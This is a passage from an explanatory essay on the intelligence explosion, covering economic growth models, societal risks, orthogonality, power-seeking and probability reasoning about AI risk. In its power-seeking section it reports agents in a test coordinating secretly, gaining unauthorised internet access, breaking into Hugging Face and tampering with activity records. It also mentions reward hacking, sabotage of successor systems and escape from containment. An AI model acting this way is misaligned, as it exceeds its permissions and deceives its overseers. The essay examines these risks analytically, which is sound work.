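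The six-year result also depends on other assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that AI does all software research from the start, which is the condition of the singularity hypothesis. It also relies on research returns that economists measured during much slower growth. An economy just past the 13% threshold might still need many decades to reach very high growth rates. Although the model is good evidence that the loops reinforce one another, since that follows from its structure, it is poor evidence for any particular date.

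### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones argues that the wider economy would respond slowly. He notes that electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers all transformed daily life over the past 150 years, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example of an ordinary desktop computer, which has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s but has not made its owner 100 million times more productive.

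Jones explains this with the idea of weak links. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although the rest of the machine was highly advanced. Similarly, a production process with many necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers do certain calculations very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. Growth would speed up greatly only after machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

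Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises to

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

times its old level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies this formula to three cases.

| σ | Software (2% of the economy) | All cognitive work (a third) | Everything but the last 5% |
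|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only about 19% larger. Davidson and colleagues make the assumption in the bottom row. Much of the disagreement between the two groups results from their different values for σ.

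Historical data give some support to a σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If σ were 1 and all tasks were equally important, capital's share of income should have risen about as much, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. The task estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti got it by questioning ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". The creation of new jobs for people could also explain why capital's share has risen so little.

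The formula leaves out the effect of faster research, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines continue to improve at the rate typical of American business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with a constant growth rate. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

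The first simulation is closer to explosive growth than it looks. Its long-run growth rate is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. With Jones and Tonetti's figures, Φ is 0.95, so growth would eventually reach 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, growth would reach only 9%, and if Φ were 1 or more, growth would become explosive. Small errors in the inputs could therefore completely change the long-run forecast. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to them, because the economy speeds up slowly in every version of this simulation.

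Neither simulation starts with AI doing all AI research. Jones and Tonetti treat the computer industry's past rate of improvement as an extreme case, but AI software efficiency has been improving much faster. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their different views on weak links.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. In Jones and Tonetti's model too, growth explodes once machines can do every task. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to such growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive if AI can broadly replace human labour. It calls explosive growth plausible but says that high confidence is unwarranted. The open question is how long the last human tasks would continue to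 require people. AI companies with superintelligent systems would have an enormous financial incentive to automate those tasks, and could use the systems to help do it. A fast software stage would therefore make these weak links shorter-lived than in the past, but it would not remove those that people protect by law or prefer to keep.

### Slow adoption and small gains so far

AI may be able to do a task long before it is widely used for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors. Narayanan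 and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

80,000 Hours replies that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because a digital worker could step into an existing job without the employer having to redesign anything. Falling prices would also speed adoption. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But lower prices would not shorten a hospital's approval process or settle who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake.

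AI's measured effects on the economy are still small. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. Trammell and Korinek also report that, as of 2025, economic growth was not rising and capital's share of income had increased only modestly, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large".

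These findings are evidence against the view that AI at its present level would quickly transform the economy. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after AI had taken over AI research, since that has not happened yet. Slow adoption is also a much weaker objection to the early stages than to the late ones, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without asking customers or regulators to change anything. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy but wrong about AI companies, vastly superhuman AI could exist for years while most workplaces hardly differed from today's.

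Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy still differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with others who find it plausible that world output could grow by more than 30% a year.

### Growth and wages

Trammell and Korinek conclude that the effect on growth depends heavily on which kind of work machines take over. Growth almost certainly rises sharply if machines can replace people in production, because machines can then build more machines. The outcome is much less certain if they replace people only in research. Under Bloom and colleagues' estimate of research returns, automating all research would raise long-run growth by only half, after an initial burst of faster growth. The effect could be explosive if research teams can grow very large without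 getting in each other's way, or if hardware and software keep their unusually high returns.

Natural resources would slow growth, but probably not soon. They account for less than 5% of the economy's costs, and human energy use is less than 1/5,000 of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. Even in a model where resources always account for 5% of income, full automation of production would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

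Workers would probably receive a shrinking share of this growing output. In most of Trammell and Korinek's cases with automated production, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total wages could still rise, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can be worth more than a large share of today's. If output grows a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 1%, total wages rise by two thirds. If the share falls to 0.5% instead, total wages drop by a sixth.

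The effect on wages depends partly on how closely machines resemble workers. If people remain even slightly different from machines in what they do well, their work becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful, and wages can rise quickly. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages stagnate. Wages can fall towards zero if land or other resources are also scarce, because people and machines then compete for them. Wages can also fall when robots become so productive that investors buy them instead of tools for human workers.

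Some human work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Korinek's examples include childcare, sport and religious services. He and Trammell also note that total spending on horses has not fallen close to zero, even though motor vehicles took over most of their work long ago.

Wages could rise for years before any fall. While machines take over tasks one by one, the tasks that still need people limit output, so employers pay more for them. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during this period, then drop and stay low once machines can do every task. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise a robust result, but say the later fall depends on details of the transition that nobody can yet measure.

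## What would follow for people, and which further premises each consequence needs

If people overcome the barriers to AI that can improve AI, and years of progress then take only months, people could still end up either better or worse off. Every benefit people hope for from the singularity, and every harm they fear, depends on some further premise. Curing diseases would take AI that is good at medicine as well as at AI research, and nobody could use AI to seize power without first getting far ahead of everyone else. Some of these premises could be true even if others are false.

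Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and the checks that keep any one group from holding too much power could fail. The table adds possible benefits and shows what each consequence depends on.

| Consequence | Depends mainly on | Further premise |
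|---|---|---|
| Laws, defences and safety work fall behind | Speed | AI speeds up the dangers more than the responses |
| New cures and new weapons | The level AI reaches | AI becomes superhuman in other sciences, not only in AI research |
| Benefits for everyone | The level AI reaches, and who holds the systems | Owners or governments spread the gains widely |
| Concentrated power | Who holds the systems | One group gains a lead that rivals cannot close |
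| Pressure to strike first | Who holds the systems | Rivals believe that the lead would be decisive |
| Loss of human control | What the systems aim at | AI systems have harmful goals and the means to pursue them |

### Too little time to respond

Faster AI progress could leave laws and safety research behind even without superintelligence or bad intentions. Suppose a government takes two years to pass a law about the latest AI systems. If progress is ten times as fast as it is today, AI will have advanced by what used to take twenty years when the law takes effect. Safety researchers would have the same problem, since a method for checking one AI system may not work on the system that replaces it a few weeks later.

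Society would also have less time to avoid a danger altogether, for instance by agreeing not to develop a technology. AI could help people draft laws and run safety tests, but it could do little to shorten election campaigns, clinical trials or treaty negotiations.

The new systems also have to affect the outside world. As long as a company keeps them contained and uses them only for its own research, most people have nothing new to adapt to, though the company's safety staff would still have to keep up.

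### Viruses, vaccines and software flaws

AI may not speed up attack and defence equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Suppose a virus and a vaccine each take 60 days to design, and that testing, producing and delivering the vaccine takes another 300. If AI makes design ten times faster, an attacker's total time falls by 90%, from 60 days to 6, while the defenders' falls by 15%, from 360 days to 306.

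Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a RAND Corporation report that compares attackers and defenders in five respects and finds that attackers have the advantage in four. Attackers are faster. They also need less money, since making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and vaccinating the world costs billions. They can pick any one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders must prepare for them all, and they can try again if they fail. Defenders have more money, better facilities and open access to science, but that advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

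These asymmetries do not make an attack likely, because somebody still has to want one, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) reports that 16 of 302 viruses designed by AI were viable, but they infect bacteria, not people. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the lead author of another RAND report, who thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Defenders can also prepare without knowing which pathogen to expect, for example by disinfecting the air in buildings.

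In cybersecurity, both sides work mostly with software, so Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it independently with equally good tools. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the defender will have fixed about one of the attacker's ten, leaving about nine to exploit. If each finds half, about 25 are left, and if each finds 99%, about one is left.

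The example assumes that defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A developer can often repair a software flaw with an update, but an organisation that relies on weak cryptography has to move its systems to different algorithms. The two companies had expected to finish their own move in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027, so they still need months even with replacement standards ready and a strong reason to hurry. However, they found the weaknesses before any known attack and could warn the government, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

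CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that AI has traditionally helped cyber defenders respond quickly and on a large scale, but that the most advanced systems may help attackers more.

### Cures, abundance and who would receive them

Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse add much longer healthy lives and enough wealth for everyone to live better than today's billionaires. They also warn of new biological weapons and swarms of armed drones.

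The cures and the weapons both require AI to become very good at science in general. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI might improve quickly only at the narrow skills that AI research needs. AI that improved only in this way might produce neither a cure for cancer nor a new plague. Slow laboratory experiments would also delay both, but they would probably delay weapons less, since weapons do not have to pass clinical trials.

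Even if AI produced enough wealth for everyone, some people might get none of it. Competition between AI companies might spread the gains by making their products very cheap, or governments might tax the owners and share out the proceeds. But if labour's share of income fell towards zero, as it does in some of the growth models in the previous section, most people could no longer count on a job for their share.

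According to Chan and colleagues, AI would eventually help deliver many of these benefits even at its current pace, so an explosion would mainly bring them forward by years or decades. This matters enormously to somebody who would otherwise die of cancer in the meantime. But society would gain mostly time from an explosion, while some of the possible losses, such as human extinction, are permanent.

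### A lead that rivals cannot close

Courts, elections, competing companies and foreign armies limit what any one group can do. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks would fail if one group could plan and act far better than all others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks. A few people with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a leader who had automated much of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this risk human takeover, and it would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

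All of this requires a large lead, and leads are currently short. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download are four months behind the best closed models. But if a company's progress became ten times faster and a rival followed the same path four months later, the company's four-month lead would come to equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

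Whether a four-month lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in that time. If the leader's progress levels off, the rival catches up, unless the leader has already used its advantage to stop the rival. Rivals might also steal the leader's models or copy its methods. But a company could keep its best systems secret, so comparing public models may understate the real gap.

The pressure to strike first requires far fewer premises. If a government believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, it has a reason to threaten or attack before that happens, whether or not the belief is true. The prospect of an intelligence explosion could therefore cause a war even if the explosion never happened.

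### Could a superintelligent system have any goal?

People could also lose control to the AI systems themselves. Researchers call an AI system aligned if its goals are the ones people meant it to have, and misaligned otherwise. Even a very intelligent system may not work out for itself which goals are good.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that this would not necessarily happen. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a system could use that skill to make paperclips or to cure cancer. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

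Someone can have an irrational goal and still plan well. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who does not care what he will suffer on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

Chalmers relates the question to a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that reason does not determine what anyone should value, whereas Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He adds that if Kant was right, there would also be a drawback for safety, since a very intelligent system might reject the values its designers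 gave it.

Another objection is that a truly general intelligence would question its own goals. Olle Häggström replies to a version of it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. However deeply it reflects, it will judge the change by its current goal, and protecting ecosystems would produce fewer paperclips. Häggström expects such a system to change its goal rarely, mainly when other agents respond to what its goal is. Bostrom's example is an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises, and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal.

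*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good point about animals, but developers do not have to produce AI the way evolution produced animals, and an animal that values its own survival can be very dangerous to others.

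The objection is stronger when applied to how developers train today's AI. A language model learns its skills and its knowledge of human morality from the same texts, so intelligence and decent goals might tend to go together in practice, even if an AI could in principle have one without the other. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this, because it shows that nobody can assume a superintelligence will be good but doesn't establish how likely a bad one is.

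### Would many different goals lead to a search for power?

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to fill part of this gap. Whatever an agent's final goal is, the agent will usually be more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps its present goals and acquires resources. A system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could still use more computers, and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

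Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows what agents will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To conclude that AI would permanently disempower humanity, one has to show that AI would want power strongly enough to accept that result.

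Ordinary misalignment is not enough to make a system disempower humanity. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Developers have found stranger cases. One system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's top. It learned to stand the red block upright and then let it fall. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. Thorstad points out that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that none shows anything close to a willingness to disempower humanity. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

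However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it will do. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents complete cybersecurity tests, each meant to work in isolation. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. METR's investigators found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these are not known to have caused real-world harm.

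The Hugging Face agents acquired access and information that they were not supposed to have, because these were useful for a narrow task. This is the kind of behaviour that Bostrom's thesis predicts, and it weakens Thorstad's argument from how well models understand morality. But being willing to cheat on a test is still very far from being willing to disempower humanity. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that recent philosophical criticism does not remove the safety concern but changes what evidence is needed to support it.

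In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what an agent would do if its goals were completely unknown. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. For each of four definitions of power, he proves that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

Many positions cannot be ranked in this way, though. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the others equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest will rule out the one it hates, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise the chance of that one to a half, since ruling out another would raise it only to a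 third. Predicting which kind of power an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney's model predicts much more about an agent that could gain almost total power, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve from that position. It predicts little about an agent with many strong rivals, because trying to seize power would be risky. The power-seeking argument is therefore strongest if an explosion leaves one system far ahead of all others, which is also the condition for concentrated human power. Even then, the argument depends on the agent's goals being close to random, which developers work hard to prevent. Tarsney does not claim that they will fail, but he notes that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

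An intelligence explosion would make failure more likely and harder to correct. As AI takes over research, people lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the development of its successors so that they inherit its goals.

### Chalmers on constraints and values

Chalmers thinks the values of the first systems matter most for improving the odds of a good outcome, because those systems will influence the values of the ones they build. He argues that if a system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, we cannot expect people to survive in the long run.

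Designers can write a goal directly into some kinds of AI, but if a system learns, they can only reward the behaviour they want and hope that the right values result. Developers of today's language models have to rely on the second method. The values must also survive every later generation. If each system had a 99% chance of passing them on intact, they would have only a 61% chance of surviving 49 generations.

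Chalmers suggests giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. This would slow the explosion and give laws and defences more time to catch up. Another option is to base AI on human brains, since such systems would probably share human values, including the bad ones, which people at least understand.

Chalmers also considers keeping early systems in a virtual world with no access to ours. A perfect barrier is impossible because people have to observe the systems to learn anything from them, and a superintelligence that knew something about human psychology could probably persuade somebody to let it out. He therefore recommends telling the systems as little about people as possible. Developers have since done nearly the opposite, training models on enormous amounts of human writing and giving agents access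 to the internet.

Robin Hanson argues that it matters more for AI to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that a system with different values and far more power than people would have little reason to obey it. He also expects commercial and military competition to push developers to ignore constraints that slow them down.

If people survive, Chalmers sees three possibilities for them. They could live apart from the superintelligent systems, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or moving their minds onto computers. He prefers the last option, but it helps someone only if they are still the same person afterward.

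### Reasons the effects could be milder

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why an intelligence explosion might change less than they fear. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time. Either would delay new cures as well as new weapons.

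AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions respond. If the AI is trustworthy, this is a good answer to the problem of speed. It is a weaker answer to loss of control, because people would be relying on AI systems to check other systems that might share their flaws, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

If powerful AI spread quickly to many countries and companies, this would help preserve the balance of power and could make dictatorship less likely. But it would also give more people access to dangerous knowledge of biology, which could make a terrorist attack more likely if biological attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against.

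### What people could still foresee

Vinge's claim that prediction fails past the singularity is largely right about details. Nobody today can describe an invention that only a superintelligence could make, or the exact argument it would use to persuade a president.

A beginner who cannot predict a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers succeed in giving it a particular goal, it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. If nobody knows its goals, it may still pursue things that are useful for almost any goal. This last method should work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what is useful. Thorstad's and Tarsney's objections limit how much it can predict, however.

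Physical limits would also still apply. If present physics is correct, no AI system will send a signal faster than light or run without energy. The early stages are much easier to foresee than the later ones because they would involve existing companies and governments with familiar reasons to compete, and AI systems only somewhat more capable than the ones people can study now. Most of the decisions that people could still influence would also fall in that period.

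If Vinge is right that people can foresee nothing past the singularity, neither confident hope nor confident fear is justified. People would have no more reason to expect a cure for cancer than to expect extinction, and Vinge's own prediction that the human era would end soon afterwards would also be unjustified. Complete ignorance would not make the singularity safe, or make good and bad outcomes equally likely.

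## How to put a probability on a chain of uncertain steps

Each consequence in the previous section rests on several premises, few of them certain. Its probability depends on how likely the premises are, how likely the consequence is if they hold, and whether it could happen another way.

### From "if A, then B" to the probability of B

Let A be the condition and B the consequence. P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Then

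P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)

A conditional claim such as the singularity hypothesis concerns only P(B|A). Even if that were 100%, B could still be unlikely because A was.

A may itself be a chain of steps. Its probability is then the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming all earlier steps have happened. The numbers in this example are invented, and the deadline for every step is 2040.

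| Step | Invented probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | 60% |
| AI progress speeds up greatly | 50% |
| Superintelligence follows | 60% |
| Society changes radically | 80% |

The first three steps make up A, so P(A) is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that society changes radically even if the chain breaks, perhaps because less capable AI and robots gradually spread through the economy. Then

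P(B) = 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.144 + 0.082 ≈ 23%.

More than a third of that total comes from outside the chain. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | P(B) |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| AI takes over AI research: 90% instead of 60% | 29% |
| Progress speeds up greatly: 25% instead of 50% | 16% |
| Society changes after superintelligence: 40% instead of 80% | 15% |
| Society changes by another route: 30% instead of 10% | 39% |

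The last row matters most here because the chain breaks in 82% of cases. Even if a critic shows that the chain will probably break, society may still change a lot.

People easily skip the second step, whose probability depends partly on the estimates of r discussed earlier. All but two of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural result of automating AI research. Treating the second step as certain would raise P(B) in the example from 23% to 35%.

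### Stories that seem likelier than they are

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail is another way for it to be wrong. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They told subjects about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of the subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

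Experts make the same mistake when they forecast. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though its scenario required an extra event. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

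If an AI scenario contains 20 details and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them come true is only 12%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges this problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says the team tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A vaguer forecast would have been more likely to come true, but Lifland thinks working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each is improbable.

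Readers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting the general claim because they don't believe the specific scenario. *AI 2027* could be wrong about which company leads, what China does and when robots arrive, and superintelligence could still follow from automated research. The probability of the general claim is the sum of the probabilities of every scenario in which it comes true.

### Chains that multiply down to almost nothing

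In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%, and he went on to win it.

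Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. An explainer, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gives several reasons. People avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list of stages almost always produces a smaller product. They also overlook ways to reach the outcome without passing every stage. And even people who know that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a success they have only imagined.

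A made-up version of Silver's calculation shows how much this last error can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 5% chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying that across six stages gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six 74% of the time, so the true chance is about 37%. Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the other two is about 90%.

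The steps towards a singularity could share causes in the same way. For example, if AI were good enough at research to replace every human researcher, that would be some evidence that it could also find ways around a shortage of compute. Someone who ignored this would set the probability of the second step too low.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to an outcome can lead people to overestimate its probability. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 89%. If all ten depend on the same unlikely event, so that either all happen or none does, the chance of at least one is still 20%.

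Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and some claims do need many things to go right, so Yudkowsky's recommendation not to multiply steps goes too far. It is safer to multiply the steps, estimate the final outcome directly as well, and investigate any large gap between the two answers. If several steps share a cause, that cause can also be treated as a separate step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

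The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021). He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

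Other people then estimated the probabilities of the same premises. The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their answers from May 2023. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave much higher probabilities and explained them in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

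| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
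| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Part of the difference is about values, since people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe. If the first premise were certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stayed the same, his result would rise only from 5% to 8%.

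Soares objected that Carlsmith's method biases the final probability downward. If a careful person gives each step about 50%, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares himself got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from the six-step version, and thought both were too low.

Other people's overall estimates were also higher than the product of their answers. The superforecasters' typical overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their typical answers to the six premises. Kokotajlo, a reviewer of the report, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. Some of this gap could come from routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover, as Carlsmith points out.

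Soares also showed that the estimate depends on which outcome is divided into steps. Suppose humanity can survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, if making AI safe is fairly easy, and if researchers take safety seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these steps would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. He added that some arguments do need many steps, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

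In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had earlier told Soares that he might raise his probability for the fifth premise, because if AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to disempower everybody. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable, since low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. The reviewers' estimates varied even more. The lowest, 0.00002%, came from Thorstad, whose later paper on instrumental convergence defends his doubt that AI systems would seek power on such a scale.

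Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion, so none of these figures is the probability of a harmful one. He does think a rapid rise in AI's abilities would leave less time to correct mistakes. The risk could therefore be quite different with an explosion than without one, and an overall estimate should average the two risks, weighted by how likely an explosion is.

### When the conclusion seems incredible

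People also reason from the conclusion back to the premises. If B seems to follow from A but is hard to believe, then either A is less likely than it seemed or A is less likely to lead to B than it seemed.

Suppose somebody thinks that A is 60% likely and that B has an 80% chance of happening if A does. They should then think that B is at least 48% likely. If they think B has at most a 10% chance, they have to change at least one of these estimates. They could keep the 80% and lower A to 12.5%, keep A at 60% and lower the chance of B given A to about 17%, or lower both. They could also decide that their estimate for B was too low.

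It matters whether sceptics doubt a step itself or its link to the next one, because later evidence will affect these doubts differently. If AI does take over AI research, a sceptic who doubted only that step has no remaining reason to reject what follows, but one who doubted the link can still reject it. According to Thorstad, earlier critics mostly argued that general intelligence is not a coherent idea or that human-level AI is far off. His own doubts are about the growth that is supposed to follow, so recent progress in AI weakens his position less than theirs.

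B can count against the premises only if we have a reason to think it improbable other than that it would be strange, frightening or wonderful. Thorstad cites one such reason, which is that some past growth spurts ended early.

### Do interest rates show that investors doubt transformative AI?

Investors' behaviour might provide independent evidence about B. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save today. Both beliefs should reduce saving and raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, within about 30 years.

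In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience, say 1% a year, plus the growth rate of their consumption. With ordinary growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% after five years, the ten-year rate would be 17%. The table shows the effect of less certain beliefs.

| What investors believe about the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
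|---|---|
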